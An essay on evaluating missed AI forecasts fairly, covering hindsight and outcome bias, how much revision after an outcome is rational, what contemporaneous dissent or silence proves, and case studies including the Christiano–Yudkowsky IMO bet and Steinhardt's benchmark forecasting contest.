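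A reviewer of an AI forecast might claim that training spending was bound to grow fivefold once companies saw that larger models performed better. But the same companies might have run short of chips or lost their investors, and she could have explained the slow growth just as easily. By treating the fivefold growth as inevitable, she rules out bad luck without examining it, because an inevitable outcome can't have been an unlikely one. She may also expect too few surprises next time. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 article, warns that people who see the past as free of surprises could face many in the future.

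Foreseeability is a belief about what people could have known. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe an experiment in which participants reviewed information about a hazardous stretch of railway. Those told that a severe accident had happened there said they had foreseen it to a greater extent than those who weren't told. People also mistake the ease of explaining an outcome for certainty. Roese and Vohs report that thinking of two explanations for an outcome makes it seem more foreseeable than thinking of ten, probably because two are easier to think of.

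A reviewer of AI forecasts might similarly write that any competent person reading the 2020 literature would have expected much faster algorithmic progress. She may be right, but even if the progress was inevitable, that doesn't show it was foreseeable. Suppose a company had already found a far more efficient training method and kept it secret. Rapid progress would have been nearly inevitable, but a forecaster outside the company would have had no way to know.

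Researchers disagree about how separate these components are. Groß and Bayen treat them as independent, so any one can occur alone. Roese and Vohs arrange them in a hierarchy, with beliefs about foreseeability influencing beliefs about inevitability, but admit that the evidence for this is sparse. On either view, a dated record of the forecast protects only against misremembering it, so a reviewer can quote the stated range correctly and still exaggerate how foreseeable the miss was.

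### When the probability is right and the judgement is still unfair

Outcome bias can affect even a reviewer who judges the probabilities correctly. Suppose two forecasters use the same sound method to give 90% ranges for spending at two companies, and only one range contains the actual figure. A reviewer might agree that both ranges were sound and that such ranges miss one time in ten, yet still give a lower rating to the forecaster whose range missed.

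Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this kind of judgement in 1988 by asking 20 students to rate medical decisions that differed only in who made them and how they turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of their cases with 692 people. In it, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. He or his physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

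The decision scored 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Everyone had read that the risk was 8% and had to answer a question about it correctly to continue, so they had little reason to infer from a death that the risk must have been higher. The gap was wider when the physician had made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient had (1.76 against 0.90). If that carries over to forecasting, reviewers may be harsher on professionals who advise others than on people who bet on their own views.

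Most participants thought the outcome should affect their rating, so many were applying a standard they believed in. But the 44 people who said it should not also rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). The size of that gap is very uncertain because the group was so small. Still, a reviewer's sincere promise to judge only the reasoning is weak evidence that she has done so.

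Courts face both problems when they decide whether somebody should have foreseen a harm. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Some decided at an imaginary hearing before any flood, and about three-quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Others decided at an imaginary trial after a flood had caused damage, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. The trial group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been, which suggests that they were doing more than punishing a bad result.

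These jurors had to decide whether a competent city would have taken the precaution. A reviewer of a forecast makes a very similar judgment about whether a competent forecaster would have given a wider range. Both choices have drawbacks, since flood protection costs money and a wider range gives readers less guidance. People deciding in advance feel these drawbacks, but the same drawbacks look trivial after a disaster.

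Real cases seldom allow such a clean comparison. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) cites the 2012 case in which an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. The first verdict may well reflect hindsight bias, but nobody can measure how much, because no court judged the same evidence without knowing about the earthquake. Reviews of AI forecasts have the same limitation, because nearly everyone who reads an old forecast closely already knows how it turned out.

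### How much revision is rational

A reviewer who raises her estimate of an event's probability after it happens isn't necessarily biased. If she didn't know how likely the event was, its occurrence is evidence that it was fairly likely.

Suppose she thinks that the earlier probability of an event was either 10% or 50%, and considers the two equally plausible. Her estimate is the average, 30%. The event then happens. It was five times as likely to happen if the probability was 50%, so she should now give 50% five times the weight of 10%:

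(5/6 × 50%) + (1/6 × 10%) = 43%

Moving from 30% to 43% is therefore correct, and only a move beyond 43% would be bias. If she had instead been choosing between 28% and 32%, the event would barely have changed her estimate. In general, if her estimate is m and her uncertainty about it has standard deviation s, the event should raise the estimate to m + s²/m. In the example, m is 0.30 and s is 0.20, which gives 0.43.

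In Fischhoff's first experiment, students divided 100% among four outcomes, so the average starting probability was 25%. Reading an ending raised it by 10.8 points. By the formula, that much revision would be rational for someone whose uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which doesn't seem excessive for an obscure war described in 150 words. Fischhoff himself accepted that outcomes can be informative. A judge who had seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkas, could properly raise her 50% estimate after a third Gurka victory.

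This defence is much weaker for the later experiments. Fischhoff asked the students how they would have answered if they hadn't known the ending, or how other students who didn't know it had answered. The war's ending could not have affected the answers of someone who didn't know it, so nearly all of the 9.2 and 8.7 points should count as bias.

Anyone reviewing a forecast needs to make the same distinction. An outcome can show that an event was likely without showing that it looked likely from the information forecasters had at the time, as with the secret training method.

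An outcome can still be relevant to foreseeability if the reviewer doesn't know the evidence available at the time well. Suppose she has read two of the 20 papers on training costs that were available in 2020, and costs then fell sharply. She might reasonably guess that some of the other 18 contained evidence that costs would fall. Once she has read them, she can judge foreseeability from the papers themselves, and the fall in costs should add almost nothing. A reviewer who becomes more certain that a miss was foreseeable without finding more evidence that predates the outcome has probably revised her judgment too far.

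The learning that causes the bias can also improve later forecasts. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* summarises an earlier study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people learned the true values of things they had already estimated. Their memories of their old estimates shifted towards the truth, and they made better estimates for new items. Roese and Vohs argue that people should use what they have learned when they plan ahead, but not when they judge somebody who did not yet know it. A forecaster can therefore assume a much higher rate of algorithmic progress today without conceding that her old rate was a mistake.

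### Authors who call a miss unforeseeable

People whose forecast failed have a reason to judge the outcome less foreseeable instead, because they can't be blamed for missing something nobody could have predicted. In an experiment that Groß and Bayen describe, participants imagined losing money on a risky share, and afterwards rated the loss as less foreseeable than they had before it happened. In another study, manufacturing workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who had kept theirs.

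Bad outcomes don't always have this effect. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Roese and Vohs suggest that control explains the difference, because people who feel responsible for a failure protect themselves by saying they couldn't have known, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they knew all along. If this applies to AI forecasting, forecasters would be too ready to call a miss a structural surprise, and their critics too ready to call the same miss obvious. This is a reasonable suspicion, but Groß and Bayen call the evidence mixed on whether people adjust these beliefs to protect their feelings, and most of that evidence comes from imagined scenarios.

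The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades and studied what the experts said when they were wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described their recurring defences. Most carry over easily to AI, and several amount to claims about which verdict the reviewer should reach.

| Defence | What an AI forecaster might say | What it asks the reviewer to accept |
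|---|---|---|
| It nearly happened | "The model was one point short of the score I predicted." | There was hardly a miss |
| Only the timing was off | "It will happen next year." | It is too early to judge |
| The conditions did not hold | "I assumed that chip exports would continue." | The forecast did not apply |
| Something intervened from outside | "Nobody could have predicted the new training method." | Structural surprise |
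| An unlikely outcome occurred | "I never said it was impossible." | Bad luck |
| It was the right mistake to make | "It was safer to warn too early than too late." | The error did little harm |

Any of these can be true, but Tetlock found that experts applied them unevenly. Those whose predictions had failed often argued that they had almost been right, while those whose predictions had succeeded seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong. He had also asked some of them beforehand how strongly different outcomes would count for or against their views. When the outcome went against them, they changed their minds less than their earlier answers required.

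Because experts apply the defences unevenly, a defence is more believable if the author stated it before the outcome. For example, when AI 2027 came out, one of its authors called it a fast scenario, so the team can cite that now without inventing an excuse. That defence covers progress being somewhat slower than in the scenario, but not the faulty graph.

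## What disagreement at the time can prove

A reviewer who can't trust her own sense of how likely an outcome looked can instead look for someone who predicted it. Contemporaneous dissent is a disagreeing forecast or argument that she can date to before anyone knew the outcome. Hindsight can't have distorted it, but reviewers often take it to prove more than it does. They also often read too much into finding none.

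### What counts as dissent

Dissent needs a reliable date. Authors sometimes edit blog posts after the event, so a reviewer should look for an archived copy or for replies that quote the original wording.

The disagreement also has to concern the same quantity as the forecast. Someone who wrote in 2020 that AI would soon transform the economy was not disputing Cotra's halving time for algorithmic progress. They might have accepted it and expected spending to grow faster.

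The dissenter should give a direction and preferably a size. "This number is very uncertain" is a reason to widen the range, but not to raise or lower the central value. Size matters because a dissenter can be right about the direction and still miss. If a forecaster assumed growth of 1.26x a year, a dissenter proposed 1.5x and the true rate was 3x, the dissenter's number was also much too low.

Finally, the dissent has to rest on evidence that the forecaster could have obtained, which rules out a company's unpublished results.

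Dissent that passes these tests still varies in strength, and much of what people offer as dissent fails at least one of them.

| Form | Example | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical forecast or bet | "There is a 60% chance that the halving time is under a year." | How strongly the outcome favours one forecaster over the other |
| Specific written objection | "This halving time comes from image classifiers, and language models are improving faster." | Whether the reasoning was sound on the evidence then available |
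| General doubt | "Forecasts like this always underestimate progress." | That somebody distrusted the forecast |
| Recollection of a private belief | "I always thought the estimate was too slow." | Very little |

Recollections are the weakest evidence of disagreement because people misremember their own forecasts, as Fischhoff and Beyth found with predictions about Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. This is a reason to be cautious about later claims that people at Open Philanthropy privately disagreed with the biological anchors report. An email from the time would be much better evidence.

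A bet with written terms leaves little room to argue later about what the dissenter meant. For example, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a bet with Michael Vassar about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. The author and Vassar took most of their conditions from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus and named a third person to settle disputes. But a bet doesn't always reveal what the bettor believes. Vassar asked the author by email how winning such bets could change people's minds, and someone who bets partly to persuade may accept worse odds than someone who bets only for money.

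A numerical forecast ranks above an argument because a reviewer can score it, but the argument is often more useful for judging whether an outcome was foreseeable. A reviewer can check an argument against the evidence available at the time, whereas a number given without reasons may be a guess.

### From "someone predicted it" to "it was foreseeable"

Critics of a missed forecast often quote one correct dissenter and conclude that the forecaster should have known. Written out in full, their argument is:

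1. Before the outcome, someone forecast it or argued that it would happen.
2. The forecaster could have obtained that forecast or argument.
3. A competent reader could have seen, from the evidence then available, that it deserved more weight than warnings pointing elsewhere.
4. With that much weight on it, the outcome would have had substantial probability.
5. Therefore the outcome was foreseeable.

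A dissent from the time shows that someone predicted the outcome, and if the dissenter published the prediction, the forecaster could probably have read it. But the dissent alone can't establish whether a competent reader could have told it apart from equally confident warnings that turned out wrong.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter met this problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and she judged that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy (quoted in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*). Even so, none of the last-minute estimates of Japan's targets included Pearl Harbor.

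She explained the failure by distinguishing signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. History News Network lists competing warnings about Soviet territory in Siberia, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. In Washington, signals about Pearl Harbor also competed with a great many from the war in Europe. American forces had already gone on alert three times that year, in June, July and October. In November, nobody could pick out the messages that pointed to Hawaii and dismiss the ones about Panama, as an investigator could after the attack.

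The value of a warning therefore depends on how often similar warnings appear when nothing is about to happen. Blum and Pate-Cornell (2015), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst who must either raise the alarm or wait, and who updates the probabilities of different scenarios as signals arrive. A much simpler calculation shows why false alarms matter. Suppose an event has a 5% probability, and a warning would appear 60% of the time if the event were coming. If such warnings appear only 2% of the time when it isn't coming, then:

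probability after a warning = (5% × 60%) ÷ (5% × 60% + 95% × 2%) = 61%

If they appear 20% of the time when it isn't coming, the same warning raises the probability only to 14%.

A reviewer who finds an old paper predicting faster algorithmic progress should also read papers of similar quality that predicted a slowdown. If those were just as well argued, the paper that proved correct gave the forecaster little reason to change her central value. Counting warnings can also mislead. Five posts that repeat one argument provide little more evidence than one, since they will all be right or wrong together.

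Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, puts more of the blame on the people who received the warnings. According to Jamie Sculerati's review of his book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, where American forces surprised the Japanese. He concluded that analysts presented useful information before both battles, but commanders took warnings of a carrier attack seriously only before Midway. If he is right, a receptive reader can sometimes tell signals from noise. The comparison is not quite fair to the commanders at Pearl Harbor, because those at Midway already knew that Japan had carried out one such attack.

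A good dissenter proves more than that the idea was available. If a competent person with the same evidence gave the outcome 40%, then competent use of that evidence could produce 40%. But this doesn't show that competent use *would* have produced 40%, because the original forecaster may have been just as competent and reached 5%.

This argument does hold against a forecaster who knew about the dissent and ignored it. If she had no good reason to trust her own judgement over the dissenter's, she should have moved towards the dissenter's estimate. A simple average of 5% and 40% is 22.5%, which is more than the 10% that a 90% range can leave out.

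### What silence can prove

Conversely, defenders of a missed forecast sometimes argue that since nobody predicted the outcome, nobody could have. The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone who had seen the evidence would have published it.

Finding no published disagreement with a forecast is stronger evidence that the miss was unforeseeable when people in the field publish their disagreements freely. Suppose that in such a field a reviewer would have a 90% chance of finding a published disagreement if good evidence for the outcome existed, and a 5% chance if it didn't. Finding none is then 9.5 times as likely if there was no good evidence (95% versus 10%). If people in the field rarely publish disagreements, so that the 90% chance drops to 20%, finding none is only about 1.2 times as likely (95% versus 80%), which is very weak evidence.

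Economists have studied why people keep such disagreements to themselves. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein considered managers whose employers are trying to judge their skill. Skilled managers tend to reach similar conclusions because they observe the same truth, while unskilled managers' conclusions are scattered. A manager who is wrong along with the others can share the blame, but one who is wrong alone looks unskilled. A manager may therefore follow the others even when her own evidence supports a different conclusion.

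Professional forecasters also have an incentive to stay close to the consensus. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000) that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, and that bold forecasts put their jobs at greater risk. If something similar happens in AI forecasting, a junior researcher whose own analysis gives 3x a year for algorithmic progress might publish 1.6x because respected colleagues say 1.3x. A reviewer would later find a tight cluster of forecasts and wrongly conclude that all the evidence had supported similar numbers.

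Deference can hide evidence even if nobody is worried about their career. Suppose each forecaster's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and two respected forecasters have independently concluded that progress will be slow. A third has evidence that it will be fast. Her evidence cancels one of theirs, so the probability that progress will be slow is still 70%. She sensibly publishes "slow", and her contrary evidence never enters the record. A reader who treats the three forecasts as independent will overcount the evidence for slow progress.

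Forecasters can also have reasons to exaggerate a disagreement. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999) that the economic forecasters who gained most from publicity tended to stray furthest from the consensus. Many AI forecasters publish on personal blogs and want attention, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that they all herd toward the consensus. Some may publish forecasts that are further from it than their real views.

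Confidentiality hides dissent more completely. Before Pearl Harbor, very few people saw the decoded Japanese messages, known as MAGIC, and only briefly. The CIA review quotes Wohlstetter's finding that these readers had no time to examine the material critically, and that each assumed the others would interpret it the same way. An employee of an AI company might similarly see results that contradict a public forecast and be unable to say so. If her warning becomes public years later, it refutes the claim that nobody could have known, but it doesn't count against an outside forecaster.

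### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, had long disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a question that would test their views within a few years, and settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A gold medal usually requires solving four or five of the contest's six problems.

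Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his and Yudkowsky's final positions on whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%.

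Yudkowsky and Christiano were not always forecasting the same event. Yudkowsky originally gave his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". A system finished in November 2025 that then solved that July's problems would have met his wording but not Christiano's. Traders argued about this on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market. Christiano confirmed there that the system had to exist before the contest. His comment that Yudkowsky had never offered a more precise definition is also on Manifold.

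During the exchange, Christiano first put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%, then the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. When he looked through ten past contests, he found that he had underestimated how often four solved problems were enough for gold. He thought a very impressive theorem prover could plausibly have won gold in two of those years and might have managed it with difficulty in another four, so he raised his estimate to 8%. If he had stayed at 4%, a reviewer could have found the mistake from the medal thresholds, without knowing the outcome.

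In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased reasoning model had reached gold-medal level. The blog post *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* pointed out that the claim still needed independent verification. Manifold's question resolved on 9 December. According to a comment under Christiano's post, it resolved "yes" with his confirmation.

The outcome favours Yudkowsky's forecast by the ratio of the two probabilities:

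16% ÷ 8% = 2 to 1

A reader who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. One who had trusted Christiano three times as much as Yudkowsky should still favour Christiano, by 3 to 2. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only 92% ÷ 84%, or 1.1 to 1, so he would have needed about eight such results to gain as much as Yudkowsky did from one. This is fair to Christiano, because if his odds were right, an AI would fail at such a challenge more than eleven times as often as it succeeded. But the disagreement would be slow to settle, since reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly a hundred independent questions with these probabilities.

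Christiano had published the same calculation in advance, giving Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit (a factor of two) if an AI won and himself an eighth of a bit if none did. One reader thought even a factor of two was far too much, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, which is poor evidence about whose broader view of AI is correct.

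He had also given an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of these contests. OpenAI's model solved five problems in 2025 but not the sixth, which was the hardest under his rule. He had written beforehand that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind somewhat less.

The record offers little evidence that Yudkowsky foresaw the result. He gave a 16% chance that an AI would win, so he expected that none would. He gave that figure after a reader told him that Metaculus forecasters were at about 8%, and he said he had not looked at any measures of progress. His reason was that theorem proving seemed to be one good idea away from rapid improvement, but he couldn't say what the idea was or whether anyone had already published it, so Christiano had little to check. If Christiano had moved halfway to Yudkowsky's figure, he would still have been at only 12%.

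The published gap was also wider than it would have been if both men had deferred to each other. Yudkowsky said that hearing Christiano's 1% had probably shifted his own view somewhat, but he left that shift out of his figure so that they could compare their independent judgements. Including it would have reduced the recorded disagreement without any change in the two men's evidence.

Some readers of Christiano's post disagreed with him more strongly than Yudkowsky did. One put the probability at 30% but, when asked why, could offer only an intuition. On Manifold, a trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40% but complained that the bet would tie up his play money for years. That long a wait gives people little reason to correct a bad price.

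The most useful objection came from a former juror at the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO. The juror argued that a program could very probably solve most of the geometry problems already, and gave better than even odds that AI could solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. In a typical year, it would then need only one more problem of medium difficulty for gold. The juror gave no overall probability, so nobody can score this as a forecast. But Christiano could have checked each step in 2022, and the argument is a better reason to think 8% was too low than Yudkowsky's 16% is.

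## Misses that nearly everyone shared, and whether they recurred

Christiano's 8% had critics at the time, so a reviewer can check their arguments. A reviewer has less to go on when nearly everyone who published a number was wrong in the same direction. The forecasters can point out that nobody did better, but they may all have made the same mistake. The best-documented case is a contest that began in 2021. Its questions covered four years, so a reviewer can also see how forecasters responded to the first miss.

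### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine learning group at UC Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central estimates.

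MATH and MMLU test language models. MATH uses competition maths problems, and MMLU uses multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth benchmark uses CIFAR-10 images to measure adversarial robustness, which is how accurately a classifier labels images altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
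|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, far above it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes, in the upper part |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes, in the lower part |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, and it rose by 43. Robustness improved less than they expected. Steinhardt was worried by the two results together, because they suggested that AI systems were gaining abilities quickly and safety properties slowly.

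A calibrated forecaster has a 5% chance of missing two or more of four independent 90% ranges. But MATH and MMLU scores both depend on how good language models are, and if their ranges always hold or miss together, the chance of missing both is 10%. So the number of misses is only weak evidence of poor calibration. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence, because the forecasters gave almost no probability to a score that high.

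The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model, and Google published it on the day the question resolved. People told Steinhardt that this was a coincidence. If Google had published it a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high.

This excuse works only for the 2022 question. The same forecasters had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, and the contest's range for mid-2025 was only about 40% to 60%. The best score was 69.6% by June 2023 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*), and a Metaculus question (Barnett, 2021, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*) resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024. A one-day delay would therefore have postponed the miss by a year at most.

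### Surprising progress or bad forecasters?

Steinhardt had three reasons to suspect that his forecasters had done a poor job. The prize money for each benchmark was only $5,000 over four years, or about $80 per participant. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. And the participants might have been better at forecasting geopolitics, the usual subject of such contests, than AI. To test these explanations, he looked at forecasts by people less affected by these problems.

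Eli Lifland, later a co-author of AI 2027, had posted his own contest forecasts and agreed that his MATH forecast was quite poor. The software limited how wide a distribution could be, but he had not used the widest one allowed. He thought it 90% likely that, even without the limit, the actual result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU the limit had annoyed him at the time, and he saw a 40% chance that removing it would have put the result inside his 90% range. The limit is therefore a weak excuse for his MATH miss and a partial one for his MMLU miss.

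Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. Their software accepted any distribution, but they still gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by 2026. He inferred that they would have given a much lower probability for 2022, and that inference seems safe.

Steinhardt may have had one independent check here instead of two, because Lifland may have worked on the commissioned forecast. Lifland calls Samotsvety his team in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, and Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists first places in a forecasting competition in 2020 and 2021 for a team of three that included an "Eli".

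The last comparison was with Steinhardt's own expectations. He hadn't published a number in 2021, but he had written that a forecast above 50% for 2025 surprised him and that the implied path to 80% by about 2028 seemed "wild". He guessed that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. This is weak evidence about researchers in general, and a year later Steinhardt acknowledged relying on informal hallway conversations.

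He concluded that progress really had been surprising. In a later comment, he said that in retrospect the contest's participants seemed to be either weak on AI questions or not trying hard enough. But he repeated that very good forecasters who specialised in AI were surprised too.

His test makes it unlikely that low pay and clumsy software were the main causes of the MATH miss. But it can't establish that the miss was a structural surprise, because it compares forecasters only with one another, not with the evidence they had in 2021.

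### The LAMBADA base rate

Commenting on the results, the AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that by 2021 people had tried only a few models and methods on MATH, so nobody knew how much a serious attempt would gain. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance. He suggested that they could have checked how fast scores usually rise after researchers publish a new benchmark. His example was LAMBADA, a test of word prediction, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He admitted that he was reasoning after the fact and had made no such forecast himself.

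The LAMBADA scores were public well before 2021, so they belong to the information set. But their jump is almost identical to the one on MATH. That is a reason for caution, because someone who already knows that MATH went from 7% to 50% can search dozens of benchmarks until she finds another that did the same.

Whether the central 90% range for MATH should have reached 50% depends on the share of comparable benchmarks that had jumped this far, which nobody had counted. A central 90% range leaves a 5% chance of a value above it. If LAMBADA was the only one of ten such benchmarks to jump this far, the base rate was about 10%, and the range should have reached 50%. If it was the only one of 50, the base rate was 2%, and the range could have stopped lower.

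Lifland guessed that fast progress on new language benchmarks had been common since the arrival of transformers, the design behind today's language models. On SuperGLUE, for example, a model beat the human score in about a year and a half. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, he listed neglecting this base rate among his mistakes. He also thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew them to language models. However, he already knew the outcome when he wrote this, and he had not seen a thorough count of such cases.

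Other evidence from the time pointed the opposite way. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) summarises an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus from July 2021, a month before the contest opened. The analysis found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A contest participant who checked how similar forecasts had done would have found no reason to raise her own.

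A central estimate near 13% was therefore defensible in 2021, but the narrow range is harder to defend. Forecasters could have made Evans's point, that few people had yet tried to solve MATH, without a base rate or knowledge of the outcome, and it was a good reason to set a wider range in case of a jump.

### What a shared miss shows

Individual carelessness is a poor explanation when everybody misses. If ten forecasters each have an independent 10% chance of carelessly guessing far too low, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. A miss they all share must have a common cause, which could be a change in the world that none of them foresaw or a mistake they all made.

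If nearly everyone made the same miss, that is a fair defense against the charge that one forecaster was unusually careless, but it doesn't show that the miss was unavoidable. A whole field can fall short of competent forecasting. Ten surveyors who measure a plot with the same faulty tape will all get the wrong length, and none will have done worse than the others, though any of them could have checked the tape.

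AI forecasters share data, methods and software. A participant who commented under *AI forecasting two years in* recalled that Hypermind displayed the current score beside the forecasts, and suspected that this led the less informed forecasters to predict lower scores.

Epoch AI found a clearer example when it reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year, and gave every participant the same starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion, so anyone who multiplied the survey's figure by an expected growth rate started about a quarter too low. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

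The faulty starting figure explains only part of the miss. Many participants seemed to expect revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the better figure would have given only $19.2 billion. A reviewer should therefore attribute the miss partly to the survey organisers' error and partly to the participants' growth estimates.

### When a repeated miss counts

A reviewer can often learn more from a forecaster's next forecast than from her first. Before June 2022, she might not have thought that a score could jump by 40 points in a year. Afterwards she had evidence that it could, so she had less excuse for not allowing for another such jump.

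Suppose a reviewer thinks a first miss is equally likely to be a one-off surprise that the forecasters learned from or the result of a faulty method that they kept using. With the miss rates used earlier, 10% for calibrated forecasters and 50% for overconfident ones, a second miss makes the faulty method five times as likely as the one-off surprise, and a third makes it 25 times as likely.

A second miss counts in this way only if the forecasters knew about the first when they made the second forecast. The contest's original MATH forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all far too low, but forecasters made them in 2021, before the first miss, so a reviewer should count all four misses as one failure.

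If a different group makes the second forecast and gets it right, the outcome was probably foreseeable by then, but that doesn't show that the first group learned anything.

Forecasters can still cite Hendry and Mizon's point that errors can recur after an unnoticed shift, but this defence is weaker once a large miss has revealed the shift.

### The contest's second year

In July and August 2022, just after the first results, people made new forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt entered the competition and compared his forecasts with those on Metaculus and Hypermind. By the deadline, GPT-4 had raised the MMLU record to 86.4%, and a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics had reached 69.6% on MATH.

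Hypermind's range contained the MATH result this time, and was narrower than Steinhardt's. But its MMLU forecast missed badly again. Its July median was 72.5%, and the result was far outside its distribution. Both results were well within what Steinhardt expected, with MMLU at his 66th percentile and MATH at his 41st. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than him.

The second MMLU miss looks like a modeler error. Two other forecasts from July gave the outcome substantial probability, so it was foreseeable by then, and Hypermind's participants had another month to gather information. Steinhardt had also warned publicly that 72.5% seemed too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models should already give 74.2%. That figure was still 12 points below the result, but participants could also see his full published distribution before their deadline.

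Two things might make the second miss less blameworthy. The participant who mentioned the display of current scores also remembered that the width of distributions had been capped the year before, and asked whether the 2023 figures included old forecasts that nobody had updated. If they did, part of that miss was carried over from the first. The same participant had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Confidentiality kept a well-informed forecaster out of the crowd, although Metaculus did well enough with public information.

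Steinhardt had published his reasons as well as his numbers, so he could check whether he had been right for the reasons he gave. He had expected MATH scores to rise by about 14 points, through improvements such as better prompting and more training on mathematics. He put the actual gain at 18 points and guessed at its sources:

| Source of the gain on MATH | Points |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 |
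| A larger model | +5 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | +4 |
| More training data | +2 |
| Less specialised training on mathematics | −1 |

He had foreseen most of these, but he forgot that larger models usually also get more data, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respect. This breakdown is better evidence of understanding than the percentiles alone, but he made it himself, and too little about GPT-4's training is public for anyone to check it closely.

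### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put similar questions to a larger group in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts on particular risks. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October, four months after the jump on MATH, and at least one cited that jump as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

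By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades the forecasts. For the AI questions, it reports the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
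|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

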